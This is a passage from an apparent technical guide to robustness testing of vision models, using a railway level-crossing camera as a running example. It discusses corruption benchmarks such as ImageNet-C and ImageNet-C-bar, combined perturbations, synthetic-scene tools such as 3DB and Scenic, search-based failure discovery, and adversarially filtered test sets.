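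To check realism, Kar and colleagues created out-of-focus versions of 200 images with their own method and with Adobe After Effects, a commercial program for high-quality visual effects. One model's errors on the two sets had a correlation of 0.80, while ImageNet-C's defocus blur matched After Effects less well. Because After Effects also simulates blur, this result is little evidence that the method matches the effects of real lenses or real weather.

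The new set also keeps some of the old choices. When a corruption had a counterpart in ImageNet-C, Kar and colleagues set its strength at each level so that the images were, on average, as similar to their originals as ImageNet-C's were. This makes the two benchmarks comparable but carries over the arbitrary scale. They also acknowledge that they didn't balance the number of corruptions per family.

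One of their training experiments points to a bigger problem. They further trained a network that estimates surface orientation on the flat corruptions. Its error fell by 10% on flat corruptions (from 6.43 to 5.78) but by only 3% on depth-aware ones (from 6.13 to 5.94), so much of the improvement was specific to the kind of image it had been trained on.

### When training resembles the test

The rules of ImageNet-C discourage training on its 15 corruptions, so developers usually leave them out of their augmentations. *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness* (Mintun, Kirillov and Xie, 2021) found that the remaining augmentations can still resemble a test corruption and improve results on it. The study trained networks on images made by overlaying several shifted copies of a photograph. These images look blurred, and the networks did much better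 on motion blur than one trained on clean images, even though no training image contained motion blur. Overlaying copies with changed colours did not produce this gain.

To measure this kind of resemblance, they needed a distance between transformations of images. They trained a network on ordinary images and used the activations of its last hidden layer, $h(x)$, as a description of image $x$. A transformation $t$ then gets a description of its own, namely the average change it causes over a fixed sample $D_S$ of images:

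$$g(t)=\mathbb{E}_{x\in D_S}\big[h(t(x))-h(x)\big]$$

Two transformations are similar if their descriptions lie close together, whatever code produced them. An augmentation scheme, however, is a whole distribution $p_a$ of transformations, and so is a corruption, $p_c$. Mintun and colleagues compare the two with the minimal sample distance:

$$d_{\mathrm{MSD}}(p_a,p_c)=\min_{a\in\mathbb{A}\sim p_a}\big\lVert g(a)-\mathbb{E}_{c\sim p_c}[g(c)]\big\rVert$$

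Here $\mathbb{A}$ is a finite sample of augmentations, 100,000 in their experiments. The formula finds the single augmentation closest to the corruption's average position.

The closest augmentation matters more than the average one because a network can learn from rare examples. Mintun and colleagues trained networks on mixtures of impulse noise and motion blur and tested them on impulse noise. As the share of impulse noise in the mixture shrank, the distance between the training and test averages grew steadily, but the error stayed low until almost no noisy images were left. An augmentation scheme that occasionally produces something like the test corruption is therefore enough.

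They then tested the measure on $2^9=512$ schemes, one for every subset of nine basic operations, five geometric and four that change colours. They trained a network with each scheme on CIFAR-10 and tested it on the same 15 corruptions. For 12 of the corruptions, the rank correlation between minimal sample distance and error was above 0.6, meaning that networks trained with schemes closer to the corruption tended to make fewer errors. The correlation reached 0.90 for impulse noise and 0.86 for motion blur. The exceptions were pixelation (0.35), JPEG compression (0.33) and brightness (0.27). The measure is therefore useful for anticipating problems with noise and blur, but not reliable for compressed video.

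### A second benchmark, equally hard but different

If a model scores well on ImageNet-C partly because the corruptions resemble its training images, its score should get worse on corruptions that resemble neither those images nor ImageNet-C. Mintun and colleagues built a set of such corruptions, called ImageNet-C-bar.

They started with 30 new corruptions, adapted from image filters available online, at ten severities that left the pictures interpretable. From these they sampled 100,000 candidate benchmarks, each with ten corruption types at five severities. They kept a candidate only if an ordinarily trained network's average error was within 1% of its error on ImageNet-C, because searching for distant corruptions would otherwise have mostly turned up very hard ones. For each candidate they measured how far its corruptions lay, on average, from their nearest neighbours in ImageNet-C. The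 final benchmark consists of the ten types that contributed most to this distance, including checkerboards, concentric sine waves, sparkles and a distortion like light passing through rippling water.

Mintun and colleagues settled on the selection method before looking at any results for augmentation schemes. They trained their own ResNet-50 networks with four schemes: AutoAugment, which uses learned combinations of common edits; Stylized-ImageNet, which repaints photographs in other visual styles; AugMix, which overlays several edited copies of an image; and Patch Gaussian, which adds noise to square patches.

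| Training | Error on ImageNet-C | Error on ImageNet-C-bar | Gain over ordinary training, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.1% | 57.7% | |
| AutoAugment | 55.0% | 55.7% | 3.1, then 2.0 |
| Stylized-ImageNet | 52.4% | 55.8% | 5.7, then 1.9 |
| AugMix | 49.2% | 52.4% | 8.9, then 5.3 |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3% | 56.6% | 8.8, then 1.1 |

On ImageNet-C, Patch Gaussian matches AugMix and beats AutoAugment by 5.7 points. On the new corruptions, it loses almost all of its advantage over ordinary training and does worse than AutoAugment. The ordinary network does about equally well on both sets, so the new images are not simply harder. Five networks whose robustness doesn't come mainly from augmentation also showed no consistent loss, and the error of one fell from 44.5% to 41.1%.

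The evidence that Patch Gaussian loses its lead on the new corruption types is convincing, but the evidence that AutoAugment does better on them is weaker. Patch Gaussian has more errors than AutoAugment on five of the ten types and fewer on the other five. The average difference is 0.9 points, with a standard error of about 1.3 points if the ten types are treated as a random sample of possible corruptions. Repeated training runs vary by only 0.3 or 0.4 points, but that variation doesn't include the uncertainty from the choice of corruptions. Mintun and colleagues make a similar point by leaving out two types, the checkerboards and one kind of noise, after which the error is 57.4% for ordinary training, 57.3% for AutoAugment and 57.2% for Patch Gaussian.

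ImageNet-C-bar also doesn't show which method to choose. Few cameras record anything like concentric sine waves, and Patch Gaussian might still work well for a railway with a noisy night camera. ImageNet-C-bar helps check how far a good result extends to other distortions. LAION-C, a later set of deliberately unfamiliar distortions, develops this idea further.

### Holding out whole types of corruption

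Developers are used to keeping some photographs unseen until the final test, and Mintun and colleagues propose treating corruptions the same way. In their analogy, the augmentations are the training set and the corruptions are the test set, and both are tiny. ImageNet-C may contain millions of images, but it has only 15 types of corruption, and some augmentation schemes combine only about ten basic operations. Adding more photographs doesn't help show whether a model can handle a type of corruption outside those 15.

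Mintun and colleagues suggest dividing dissimilar corruptions into a validation group, which developers can use while they work, and a test group reserved for the final evaluation. Hendrycks and Dietterich supplied four extra corruptions for validation: speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter on the lens and changed colour saturation. Mintun and colleagues consider these too similar to the 15 main corruptions. Tuning a model on speckle noise, for example, also prepares it for the other kinds of noise.

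Holding types out would be costly if training on a wide range of other corruptions used up much of a model's capacity. In their appendix, Mintun and colleagues looked at this on CIFAR-10. They drew 100,000 AugMix transformations, sorted them by distance from the test corruptions and trained networks on subsets:

- About 1,000 randomly chosen transformations matched the full scheme, which would normally generate some 5 million.
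- The 100 or so closest transformations beat the full scheme, but even the best such subsets gained only about one percentage point.
- The most distant transformations alone lowered accuracy by about five points.

Filling most of the training set with irrelevant transformations raised the error on corrupted images by about a point, while including no relevant ones raised it by five. A team that doesn't know what conditions its camera will be used in should therefore prefer a broad mix. The experiment covers one scheme on small images and measures errors only on corrupted ones, so the harm from irrelevant transformations could be larger elsewhere.

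### Perturbations in combination

ImageNet-C applies one corruption at a time. At the level crossing, several can occur together, since fog comes with poor light and a passing lorry can shake the camera in any weather. *TestifAI* (Arif, Botoeva and Hartung, 2026) gives the example of a lane-detection model that copes with fog and with motion blur but fails when both are present.

A simple threshold can cause this. Suppose a model recognises a person as long as the outline keeps at least 30% of its normal contrast. Fog and motion blur each leave 50% of the contrast, so the model always passes when tested on either one. Together they leave 25%, so it always fails. Testing perturbations one at a time would not reveal this failure, however many were tested.

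As with the conditions of use, the number of combinations grows quickly as perturbations are added. Three perturbations with six levels each, counting "none" as a level, give 216 tests. Four perturbations give 1,296, of which only 171 involve two perturbations or fewer. TestifAI runs those 171 tests and predicts the results of the rest.

If perturbations act independently, a model's accuracy under several at once can be estimated by multiplying its accuracies under each one. In an example from Arif and colleagues, a model gets 90%, 80% and 70% of images right under three separate perturbations, so they expect $0.9\times0.8\times0.7=50.4\%$ under all three. A statistical test on accuracies measured under pairs of perturbations shows whether this rule holds. The rule needs a correction for models that also make mistakes on clean images, because multiplying counts those mistakes more than once.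 One of their models, an object detector for driving scenes, is 82.2% accurate on clean images. Two harmless perturbations would leave its accuracy at 82.2%, but the product is 67.6%. Dividing the product of two results by the clean accuracy corrects this.

For perturbations that interact, TestifAI trains a random forest, a model made of many decision trees, on the results for single perturbations and pairs. Arif and colleagues checked its predictions against complete tests of four vision models and one language model. They reported an error below 7% for the aggregate predictions for three and four perturbations, with 60–80% fewer runs of the tested models. The predictions were worst when all three perturbations were strong, which is also when they matter most. The error there reached 10.9 percentage points for one of the models.

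The method can't predict a failure that occurs only when three conditions are combined if the results for pairs show no sign of it. Arif and colleagues recommend using a small part of the budget to test triples if a team suspects such a failure. Combining perturbations also makes images unreadable sooner, so people should look at samples before counting errors as failures.

### Where models stand in 2026

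Recent benchmarks test much more capable models than ResNet-50, and the choice of perturbations still changes how the models rank. *LIBERO-MOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested seven vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and output a robot's movements. The robots carried out 40 simulated household tasks under 22 perturbations at three strengths.

Perturbations cut AVA-VLA's success rate from 95.00% to 49.67% and CogACT's from 94.00% to 58.33%. AVA-VLA went from slightly ahead to well behind, but this doesn't show that CogACT has better vision, because only ten of the 22 perturbations alter what the camera sees. The others change the instruction, the robot's sense of its own position, its movements or the objects around it. AVA-VLA was weakest on position sensing and language, where it kept 41.9% and 46.1% of its unperturbed success rate. Chen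 and colleagues weight all 22 types equally to make the mixture transparent, and they note that a robot with frequent communication delays would need different weights.

Their results for motion blur show how much depends on the severity scale:

| Length of the blur | Success kept by $\pi_{0.5}$ | Success kept by TBD-VLA |
|---|---|---|
| 5 pixels | 67.0% | about 68% |
| 9 pixels | 35.6% | about 68% |
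| 15 pixels | 0.5% | about 68% |

Testing only the mildest blur would show no difference between these two models. $\pi_{0.5}$ has the highest overall success rate under perturbation of the seven models, at 62.68%, but it is almost useless when the blur is long. Whether this weakness matters depends on how fast the camera shakes.

Saxena, Suglia and Minervini (2026), in *VLM-RobustBench*, found that how severe a perturbation looks to people is a poor guide to how much it lowers a model's accuracy. They tested 11 vision-language models, which answer written questions about images, with 49 types of alteration in 133 settings. On MMBench, a set of questions that mostly require looking at the picture, severe darkening lowered the average accuracy of nine models by 1.6 points, while the mildest glass blur lowered it by 8.1 points. Changes that resample or warp the image lowered accuracy the most,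 by up to 34 points.

An average over the 133 settings hides this pattern, because most mild alterations lower a model's score by a point or less and a few lower it far more. Molmo2-8B had the largest single drop of the nine models, 33.9 points, but also the largest share of harmless mild corruptions, 90.5%, so it ranks as the most fragile model by the first measure and the least fragile by the second. Which perturbations are on the list also matters. Flipping the picture upside down did more harm than 39 of the 42 graded corruptions at their highest severity, but a fixed camera will never produce such an image.

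Saxena and colleagues also ran every model without images, which other testers should do too. On MMMU-Pro, a set of specialist exam questions, Qwen3-VL-4B scored 31.5% with the images and 24.4% without them. Its average accuracy was slightly higher on corrupted images than on clean ones, but this is hardly evidence of robustness because the model gained so little from the images in the first place.

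Sui, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models*, took the opposite approach and kept questions that corruption affects. They started with 4,000 multiple-choice questions, applied 19 corruptions at five severities, and checked whether three small models changed their answers. They then chose 849 questions for instability and variety to form Bench-C. This selection increased the share of questions about charts, maps and web pages and reduced the share about driving. Bench-C is therefore a form of debug testing, and its scores do not measure how often models fail in use.

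Sui and colleagues tested 13 models and found that mild corruption sometimes raised accuracy while making the answers less reliable. They compared each model's probabilities for the answer options before and after the corruption. If the probability of a correct answer falls from 0.9 to 0.4 but it remains the top choice, accuracy doesn't change, although slightly more fog might make the model choose a wrong answer. Accuracy may even rise if a few wrong answers become right by a narrow margin.

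Wei and colleagues recommend keeping the clean and perturbed results for each image together, because the fall in accuracy doesn't show how many outcomes changed. It equals the share of images that go from right to wrong minus the share that go from wrong to right. If 6% of images become wrong and 5% become right, accuracy drops by one percentage point even though the corruption changed the outcome for 11% of the images.

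### A procedure for choosing perturbations

The team at the level crossing could proceed as follows.

1. **Choose families from the conditions of use.** Fog, drops on the lens, noise at night, blur from vibration and compression in the video link all belong on the list. Zoom blur does not, because the camera never rushes towards anything. If two perturbations cause errors on mostly the same images, the team should treat them as one type, or they will count double.

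2. **Set severities in physical units.** Metres of visibility, pixels of blur and the bit rate of the video link all allow comparison with records from the site. Brown and colleagues recommend plotting performance against the size of the perturbation, which shows where a model starts to fail. The tested range should extend somewhat beyond the worst recorded value, as long as people can still label the images.

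3. **Weight severities as well as types.** Suppose a model misses 5% of people in light fog, 12% in moderate fog and 40% in dense fog. Equal weights give 19%. If 75% of foggy hours are light, 20% moderate and 5% dense, the figure is about 8%. The team should also recalculate the ranking of the models under other plausible weights and say so if the winner changes.

4. **Add combinations that occur together.** Fog with night noise and rain with vibration are obvious pairs. A few triples are worth running at high severity, where predictions from pairs are least accurate.

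5. **Hold out whole types before training begins.** The tester might reserve condensation inside the housing and glare from wet rails, and tell the developers about neither. The minimal sample distance can show whether an augmentation comes close to a held-out type under another name. Like test photographs, these types stop being unseen once developers have tuned the model on the results, so the next test needs new ones.

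6. **Report every condition.** The main table should give the error rate and number of images for each type and severity, with the clean result beside it and the number of images that changed in each direction. The weighted average, the worst condition and the result on held-out types can follow as separate figures, together with the weights.

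## Building synthetic scenes and searching for failures

Perturbing an existing photograph can darken or blur a lorry at the level crossing, but it can't show the lorry from another angle. If none of the railway's photographs shows a wheelchair user from behind, half hidden by the barrier, adding fog to them will not test that view. In a synthetic scene, the tester chooses the object, its pose, the lighting, the background and anything in front of the object. The tester can change one of these and keep the rest fixed, which is nearly impossible outdoors, or change several together. The software can also label the scene automatically, because it stores the position of every object. However, a model may fail because of the rendering rather than the scene.

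### Testing a classifier with 3DB

Leclerc, Salman and colleagues (2021), in *3DB*, describe a program that places 3D objects in rendered surroundings and records how a vision model responds. A test has five steps:

1. The user collects 3D models of objects that the vision model should recognise, along with environments to put them in.
2. The user chooses what to vary, such as rotation, zoom or background. Some of these "controls" change the scene before rendering, and others alter the finished image, so the corruptions from ImageNet-C can be added on top.
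3. A search policy, which can be a simple grid, selects combinations of settings for the program to render.
4. The user loads the vision model, and the program logs its answer to every image.
5. A dashboard displays the failures, the results for each object and the averages over all objects and environments.

Leclerc and colleagues tested ResNet-18, a small ImageNet classifier with 69.8% accuracy, on objects from 16 classes. They first rendered each object in an easy pose on a white background. The classifier recognised the baseball and the lemon every time, but the mug only 13.4% of the time and the bowl only 17.5%. On ImageNet's own photographs, it gets 42% of mugs and 84% of bowls right. A low score for the mug in a cluttered kitchen therefore means little unless it is compared with scores for the same mug in other scenes. The white-background check takes almost no effort, and other testers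 should copy it.

Leclerc and colleagues rendered the mug in 408 environments and found that the classifier did best in those tagged as skies, fields or mountains and worst in those tagged as indoor, city or building. This is odd for a classifier thought to rely on context, because mugs are usually indoors. Clutter probably explains the result, since accuracy fell as the number of background edges rose.

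They then computed, for each part of the mug's surface, the accuracy on images in which that part was visible. Accuracy was lower when the inside of the mug was visible. Mugs in ImageNet's training photographs usually contain coffee, so perhaps the classifier relied on the coffee. To test this, they wrote a new control that filled the mug with any mixture of water, milk and coffee, and rendered it from viewpoints that showed the inside. The classifier's prediction stayed the same for all liquids at only 20.7% of the viewpoints. It was most likely to predict "coffee mug" when the mug contained coffee, while water shifted its predictions towards "bucket" and milk towards "cup" or "pill bottle". One person went from the hypothesis to this result in less than a day.

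The experiment is good evidence that the liquid affects this classifier's predictions on rendered mugs. Establishing that the training photographs are the reason would require retraining the classifier on photographs of empty mugs.

Some failures appear only when two controls change together. The classifier generally classified an orange correctly at double zoom, but failed when the background was one particular sunlit mountain landscape. Separate averages for zoom and background would have hidden this failure.

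Unrealistic scenes can also help identify the cause of a failure. When Leclerc and colleagues covered objects in animal skins, such as a teapot in crocodile skin, accuracy on images the classifier had previously got right fell by 90–95%, and its answers usually matched the skin better than the shape. This result gives a team reason to expect errors on unusual surfaces that do occur in practice, such as a car wrapped in advertising.

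### Recreating the rendered scenes in a real room

To check whether these failures also occur with real objects, Leclerc and colleagues set up a studio room and built a 3D model of it, matching its geometry, materials and lighting. They used objects that already had 3D models or that they could scan, and adjusted the models' surfaces by hand because scanners capture shiny materials badly.

For each object, they selected ten rendered scenes, five that ResNet-18 had classified correctly and five that it had misclassified. They placed the real object in roughly the same position, then refined the position with a phone app that laid a transparent copy of the rendering over the camera view. They photographed each scene with an iPhone and ran the same classifier on the photographs.

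The classifier was right on both the rendering and the photograph, or wrong on both, in 85% of the scenes. Random guessing would give 50%. Agreement tended to be higher for simple, non-metallic objects such as the bowl, the mug and the sandal than for the hammer and the drill. Leclerc and colleagues suggest that more precise surface textures might increase agreement, but they didn't test this.

The simulated failure rate can be inaccurate even with 85% agreement, although that agreement is encouraging for someone who wants a list of likely weaknesses. Suppose a classifier fails on 10% of all renderings and the agreement is 85% for failures and successes alike. It then fails on 8.5% of the real photographs as predicted, and on another 13.5% (15% of the remaining 90%) where it got the rendering right. The real failure rate is 22%, more than twice the simulated one, and the simulation predicts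 only 39% of the real failures.

The experiment also used only one room, one phone and one classifier, and the team had carefully matched the virtual room to the real one. A simulator of a level crossing at night would have to reproduce much more, including headlights, wet rails and moving people. Because the team recreated scenes the program had proposed, the result can't be used to estimate how often such scenes occur.

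### Varying a single failed scene

A program that places a dozen cars at random will produce cars that overlap or face sideways. *Scenic* (Fremont, Yue and colleagues, 2019) introduced a programming language that lets testers set rules for such scenes. By default, a car stands at a random point on the road and faces the direction of traffic. The tester can also require, for example, another car 20 to 40 metres ahead and up to 5° out of line. The software draws random scenes, discards those that break a rule and sends the rest to a simulator. A Scenic program is therefore an executable description of a test-case distribution, and another team can read the share of each kind of scene directly from it.

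Fremont and colleagues trained a car detector on 4,000 images from the video game *Grand Theft Auto V*. They found an image in which the detector reported a single car as three, so its precision, the share of reported cars that really exist, was 33.3%. They then wrote variations of this scene, each keeping some features and changing others, and generated 150 images per variation. These are six of the nine:

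| What varied | Precision |
|---|---|
| Model and colour of the car | 80.3% |
| Background | 50.5% |
| Background, model and colour | 61.3% |
| Position, with the car still close to the camera | 53.1% |
| Position, with the same apparent angle | 58.9% |
| Position and angle | 67.5% |

If precision stays low while a feature varies, the failure doesn't depend much on that feature. Fremont and colleagues concluded that the car's model, its closeness to the camera and the viewing angle all contributed, and that the background mattered least. They then replaced a tenth of the training images with new scenes of cars close to the camera. Precision on a general test set rose from 82.9% to 87.4%, while recall (the share of cars that the detector found) fell from 92.7% to 91.6%. When they instead used cropped, flipped and blurred copies of the one failed image, precision fell to 78.7%. All the images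 came from the same game, so these results may not hold on real roads.

The table also suggests that the background matters more than it first appears to, because the effect of the car's appearance seems to depend on it. Against the original background, changing the car's model and colour raised precision by 47 points, from 33.3% to 80.3%. Across varied backgrounds, the same change raised it by only about 11 points, from 50.5% to 61.3%. The 33.3% figure comes from a single image, so the exact difference means little.

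### Main effects and interactions

A factor's main effect is the average difference it makes over all settings of the other factors. Two factors interact if the effect of one depends on the setting of the other. Varying one factor at a time around a single scene can't separate main effects from interactions, because the tester sees each factor's effect only with the other factors at that scene's settings. A factorial design can separate them because it tests every combination of settings, or a carefully planned subset.

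Interactions can hide a serious fault completely. In this invented example, everyone in the railway's training images stood on the left and every car was on the right, so the model learned to answer from the side alone. The table gives its failure rates:

| | On the left | On the right | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Car | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Average | 50% | 50% | 50% |

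The average is the same for both sides and for both kinds of object, so neither factor has a main effect, even though the side completely determines the model's answer.

Sarkar (2026), in *Synthetic Designed Experiments for Diagnosing Vision Model Failures*, applies experimental design to vision models with a method called SDRS. A generator produces images with known settings for each factor, and the tester records the model's loss, a measure of its error, on every image. For each factor, the method then computes

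$$F=\frac{\text{variation in loss between the factor's settings}}{\text{variation in loss within each setting}}$$

Both variations are averages adjusted for the number of settings and images. An $F$ close to 1 means the factor has no detectable main effect.

Sarkar tested the method on models with planted faults. One model learned to classify simple shapes from images that showed only a few of the 40 orientations and limited each shape to its own range of horizontal positions. On balanced images, orientation had an $F$ of 45.9, which correctly pointed to the missing orientations. Horizontal position, also a planted fault, had an $F$ of only 2.1, lower than the 5.8 for size, which was not a planted fault. The audit still listed position as a fault because its effect was statistically significant, but a team working down from the highest $F$ would have reached it late.

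The invented table illustrates a possible explanation. SDRS analyses one factor at a time, so it measures only main effects, but a model that infers shape from position makes most of its mistakes on particular combinations of shape and position. Sarkar acknowledges that settings with many interactions may need larger designs and an analysis of several factors together.

Five factors with two settings each give 32 combinations. Testing a well-chosen 16 of them is enough to estimate all five main effects and all ten pairwise interactions separately, as long as interactions among three or more factors are negligible. Sarkar gives an example with eight combinations, which is enough to separate the main effects from one another, but not to separate some of them from pairwise interactions. The reported audits used 5,000 images of shapes and, in a second experiment, 400 rendered scenes, so they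 did not depend on such small designs.

Retraining on images aimed at the diagnosed faults raised accuracy on the shapes from 49.9% to 79.0%, but retraining on the same number of images drawn at random from all settings raised it to 82.4%. In the second experiment, where the model labelled every pixel of a scene, both approaches gave almost perfect results. Sarkar treats the random images as an ideal reference because they came from balanced data, but anyone with a renderer can produce balanced data. The experiments therefore support using SDRS to learn why a model fails, but they give no reason to prefer its training images to random ones.

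The method can also check the generator for defects. Sarkar built a defective generator in which changing an object's style also changed its size. The $F$ for style rose from 2.4 to 7.1, and the $F$ for size fell from 11.4 to 3.6. This check would be useful for text-controlled image generators, which often change more than the tester asked for.

### Test images generated from text

Building a 3D scene requires a 3D model of every object, whereas a text-to-image model needs only a description. In *Discovering Bugs in Vision Models using Off-the-shelf Image Generation and Captioning*, Wiles, Albuquerque and Gowal (2022) used such a model to search for failures that nobody had specified in advance. They generated photorealistic images of an object, such as a fly, and collected those that a ResNet-50 classifier got wrong. They used a captioning model to describe these failures, producing descriptions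 such as a fly on a yellow flower against a green background. They turned each description into a new prompt, generated more images and checked whether the failure rate rose. They then removed parts of the description to find the shortest version that still caused failures.

They ignored confusions between closely related classes. For three classes, the failure rates were as follows:

| Class | Generated, plain description | Generated, with the added detail | ImageNet test photographs |
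|---|---|---|---|
| Persian cat | 0.11% | 0.64% (green background) | 16% |
| Fly | 0.48% | 4.11% (on a flower) | 8% |
| Crayfish | 0.93% | 6.31% (in a net) | 18% |

A fly on a flower is about nine times as likely to cause an error as a fly in general, and the classifier often calls it a bee. The last column gives reason to doubt that the other two can be used as failure rates. The classifier failed between 17 and 145 times less often on images generated from the plain description than on ImageNet's photographs. Wiles and colleagues suggest that the generator produces more typical, conservative pictures. Comparing two descriptions can still be useful, because both sets of images come from the same generator.

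The generator's biases also affect which failures a search finds. By one estimate, only about one crayfish in 10,000 is blue, but Wiles and colleagues counted blue crayfish in 9% of a sample of generated images. Their search found the green background for Persian cats but missed snow, which raised the failure rate to 8.15% when they tried it by hand. A search that finds no failures is therefore weak evidence that a model is sound. The generator also sometimes leaves out the requested object, so somebody has to check the images.

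Wiles and colleagues also tested real images, taking 30 photographs from Google Image Search for each of four queries: ordinary flies, flies on flowers, ordinary crayfish, and crayfish in nets. Two of the flies on flowers were classified as bees, compared with none of the ordinary flies. Four of the crayfish in nets were classified as chain-link fences, compared with none of the ordinary crayfish. Both results point in the expected direction, but even the stronger one is weak evidence. If nets made no difference, all four fence errors would still fall among the net photographs about one time in 18.

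### From light snow to heavy snow

The prompt "a car in snow" doesn't specify how much snow. Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues (2025), in *CNS-Bench*, made the amount adjustable. They used a diffusion model, which generates an image by removing noise in many small steps, and trained a small set of additional weights for each combination of object class and condition. If $\theta$ stands for the original weights and $\Delta$ for the additional ones, the generator runs with

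$$\theta^*=\theta+s\,\Delta$$

At $s=0$ the generator produces the ordinary picture, and a larger $s$ adds more snow. The additional weights are active only during the last 75% of the steps, after the general layout is set, so the object mostly keeps its shape and position.

Dünkel and colleagues produced 192,168 images covering 14 conditions, six with weather, smoke or dust and eight with artistic styles, and tested more than 40 classifiers. For each picture, they could look up the failure point, the smallest $s$ at which a classifier gets it wrong. The number of failures grew gradually in snow, but many failures in cartoon style occurred suddenly at around $s=1.5$, possibly because the classifiers switched to the ImageNet class "comic book", in which case many of these failures are hardly mistakes.

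The ranking of the classifiers sometimes changed with $s$. In painting style, a standard vision transformer lost less accuracy than its competitors at a low setting and more at a high one. If the test had used only one level of "painting", the winner would have depended on an arbitrary choice of level, just as it depended on the length of the motion blur for the robots in LIBERO-MOR.

The generated weather seems to be milder than real weather, or at least easier for a classifier. Dünkel and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on OOD-CV, a collection of real photographs with labelled weather conditions. Its accuracy on generated images stayed at around 95% up to $s=1.5$ and then fell, most steeply in fog, but remained above its accuracy on the real bad-weather photographs. They suspect that those photographs also differ in image quality, size and noise. That is plausible, but results from Wiles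 and colleagues suggest that generated images may just be easier to classify.

Like the severity levels of ImageNet-C, $s$ has no physical unit, so the railway would have to match each setting to photographs taken at a known visibility before it could weight the results by foggy hours.

### Retrieving real photographs of a suspected failure

A team that distrusts generated images can look for real ones. *Adaptive Testing of Computer Vision Models* (Gao, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) introduces AdaVision, which searches LAION-5B, a collection of about five billion captioned images from the web. The user types a description such as "stop sign", and the program retrieves matching pictures using CLIP, a model that represents texts and images as points in the same space. The user marks a few results as passed, failed or off-topic. The program then combines the text's point with the points for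 up to three marked images, preferably failures, and retrieves the pictures nearest to the combined point. Repeating this moves the search towards pictures on which the tested model fails. A language model suggests further descriptions to try.

Gao and colleagues asked 40 people with relevant training to test strong commercial and research models for 15 to 20 minutes at a time. With AdaVision, they found nearly twice as many failures as with a plain text search of the same collection. Twelve of the 40 found at least two distinct failure modes with AdaVision, compared with one using the plain search. For example, participants found that Google's object detector missed stop signs and bicycles partly covered by snow.

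Using photographs avoids rendering errors, and the human in the loop discards irrelevant pictures. But people upload what they find worth photographing, usually from eye level, so the railway would find few pictures taken from a mast beside a track. The number of failures found in 20 minutes also depends on the user's skill and the quality of the search, so it measures the tool more than the model.

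### Why the hit rate of a search is not a failure rate

*Search-Based Robustness Testing of Laptop Refurbishing Robotic Software* (Isaku, Sartaj and colleagues, 2026) measures how much a search can raise the number of failures. The Danish Technological Institute is developing a robot that takes old laptops apart, using a vision model to find the screws. The paper's method, PROBE, adds a soft-edged coloured patch to a photograph and adjusts its position, size, softness and colour. It looks for a small patch that both lowers the model's confidence and makes it place its bounding boxes poorly. An evolutionary algorithm keeps 40 candidate patches, then combines and mutates the better ones over 500 generations.

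They compared PROBE with random search, which chose patches from the same range and had the same number of trials:

| Screw detector trained on | Failures with random search | Failures with PROBE |
|---|---|---|
| Black screws | 9.9% | 26.3% |
| Screws and other objects | 6.4% | 23.3% |
| Extended data with screw fixtures | 1.5% | 10.4% |

Each row uses the same detector, photographs and permitted patches, so only the search differs, and it multiplies the failures by about 2.7 to 7. Isaku and colleagues based the range of patches partly on discussions with the institute and intend them to resemble effects such as uneven lighting. But nobody measured how often such patches occur on real laptops, so neither column gives the failure rate in the workshop.

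A longer search makes the problem worse. If a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the permitted changes causes a failure, the chance of finding at least one in $n$ random trials is

$$1-(1-\varepsilon)^n$$

If $\varepsilon$ is 1 in 10,000, a search of 20,000 random changes to an image has an 86% chance of finding at least one that makes the model fail. A tester who counted every such image as a failure would report that the model fails on 86% of images, although a random change harms it only one time in 10,000. A faster computer would raise the figure further by allowing more trials in the same time, even if the model stayed the same.

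PROBE's results do contain useful information about the detectors. The three detectors rank in the same order in both columns, but each row uses different photographs, so part of the difference between detectors may come from the images. Isaku and colleagues also tested all three on the same 25 unseen photographs. The order held again, but the size of the gaps depended on the search method. Under random search, the detector trained on black screws failed about twice as often as the one trained on screws and other objects (24.3% against 11.8%), but under PROBE it failed only slightly more often (42.9% against 37.3%).

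### Real images chosen because a model failed

Selecting photographs by a model's mistakes has the same effect, even though every photograph is genuine. *Natural Adversarial Examples* (2019) introduced the best-known example, ImageNet-A. Its creators downloaded photographs from sites such as Flickr and iNaturalist, then deleted any that a ResNet-50 classified correctly or for which it gave the correct class more than 15% confidence. For dragonflies, this reduced 81,413 photographs to 8,925. The finished set contains 7,500 unmodified photographs from 200 classes, according to *Rethinking Natural Adversarial Examples for Classification Models* (2021).

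*Towards Robustness of Neural Networks* (2021) explains that the filter is there to remove easy pictures, including those that a classifier can label correctly using a simple but misleading cue, such as the grass under a horse. Other classifiers also mislabel the remaining pictures, so the errors are not just quirks of one network.

But accuracy on ImageNet-A doesn't measure accuracy on difficult photographs in general, and it is unfair to the model used as the filter. If two classifiers, A and B, each fail on 11% of the dragonflies, with half of their failures in common, they are equally accurate on the full collection. On a test set made up of A's failures, A scores 0% and B scores 50%, while a test set made up of B's failures reverses the scores. A model that resembles the filter also tends to score worse than an equally accurate model that makes different mistakes.

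Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, used a less strict filter. They wrote questions that most people can answer, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. They kept a question only if at least one model in a small panel got it wrong at least once in four attempts. They then wrote variants of each remaining question, which also had to make some model fail. Finally, they dropped any question that fewer than three of four people solved, or whose wording or picture was ambiguous, along with its variants. The final set has 544 questions, 58% of them with images.

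The best five of the 18 models tested answered 96–98% of the questions correctly on a single try. An AI model attributed 73% of all wrong answers to errors in visual perception, mostly misjudged positions and directions or miscounted objects. A second AI model agreed with the first in 84% of cases and attributed nearly the same share to perception.

This is strong evidence that current models still misperceive things that people see easily. However, the 73% figure is specific to this collection. Kelly and colleagues caution that their questions are not a uniform sample of everyday ones, and the figure depends on how many questions contain images. If perception errors occur only on questions with images and all other errors only on text, then reducing the share of image questions from 58% to 20% would lower the figure from 73% to about 33%, with no change in any model. On another set of visual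 tasks, *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) attributes 53% of failures to perception, though it uses a different list of causes.

A benchmark can also use questions that are easy for people without selecting the ones models get wrong. *HumanSightBench* (2026) argues that testers should establish whether people can solve a visual task independently of how models perform on it, and it offers 2,876 short-answer questions in seven categories. If the models' answers play no part in choosing the questions, a low score can't be a result of selecting for failures. The score still applies only to that mix of questions, and a team has to count the kinds of photos its own users take to know how often they will encounter such failures.

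## Checking that test cases are valid and realistic

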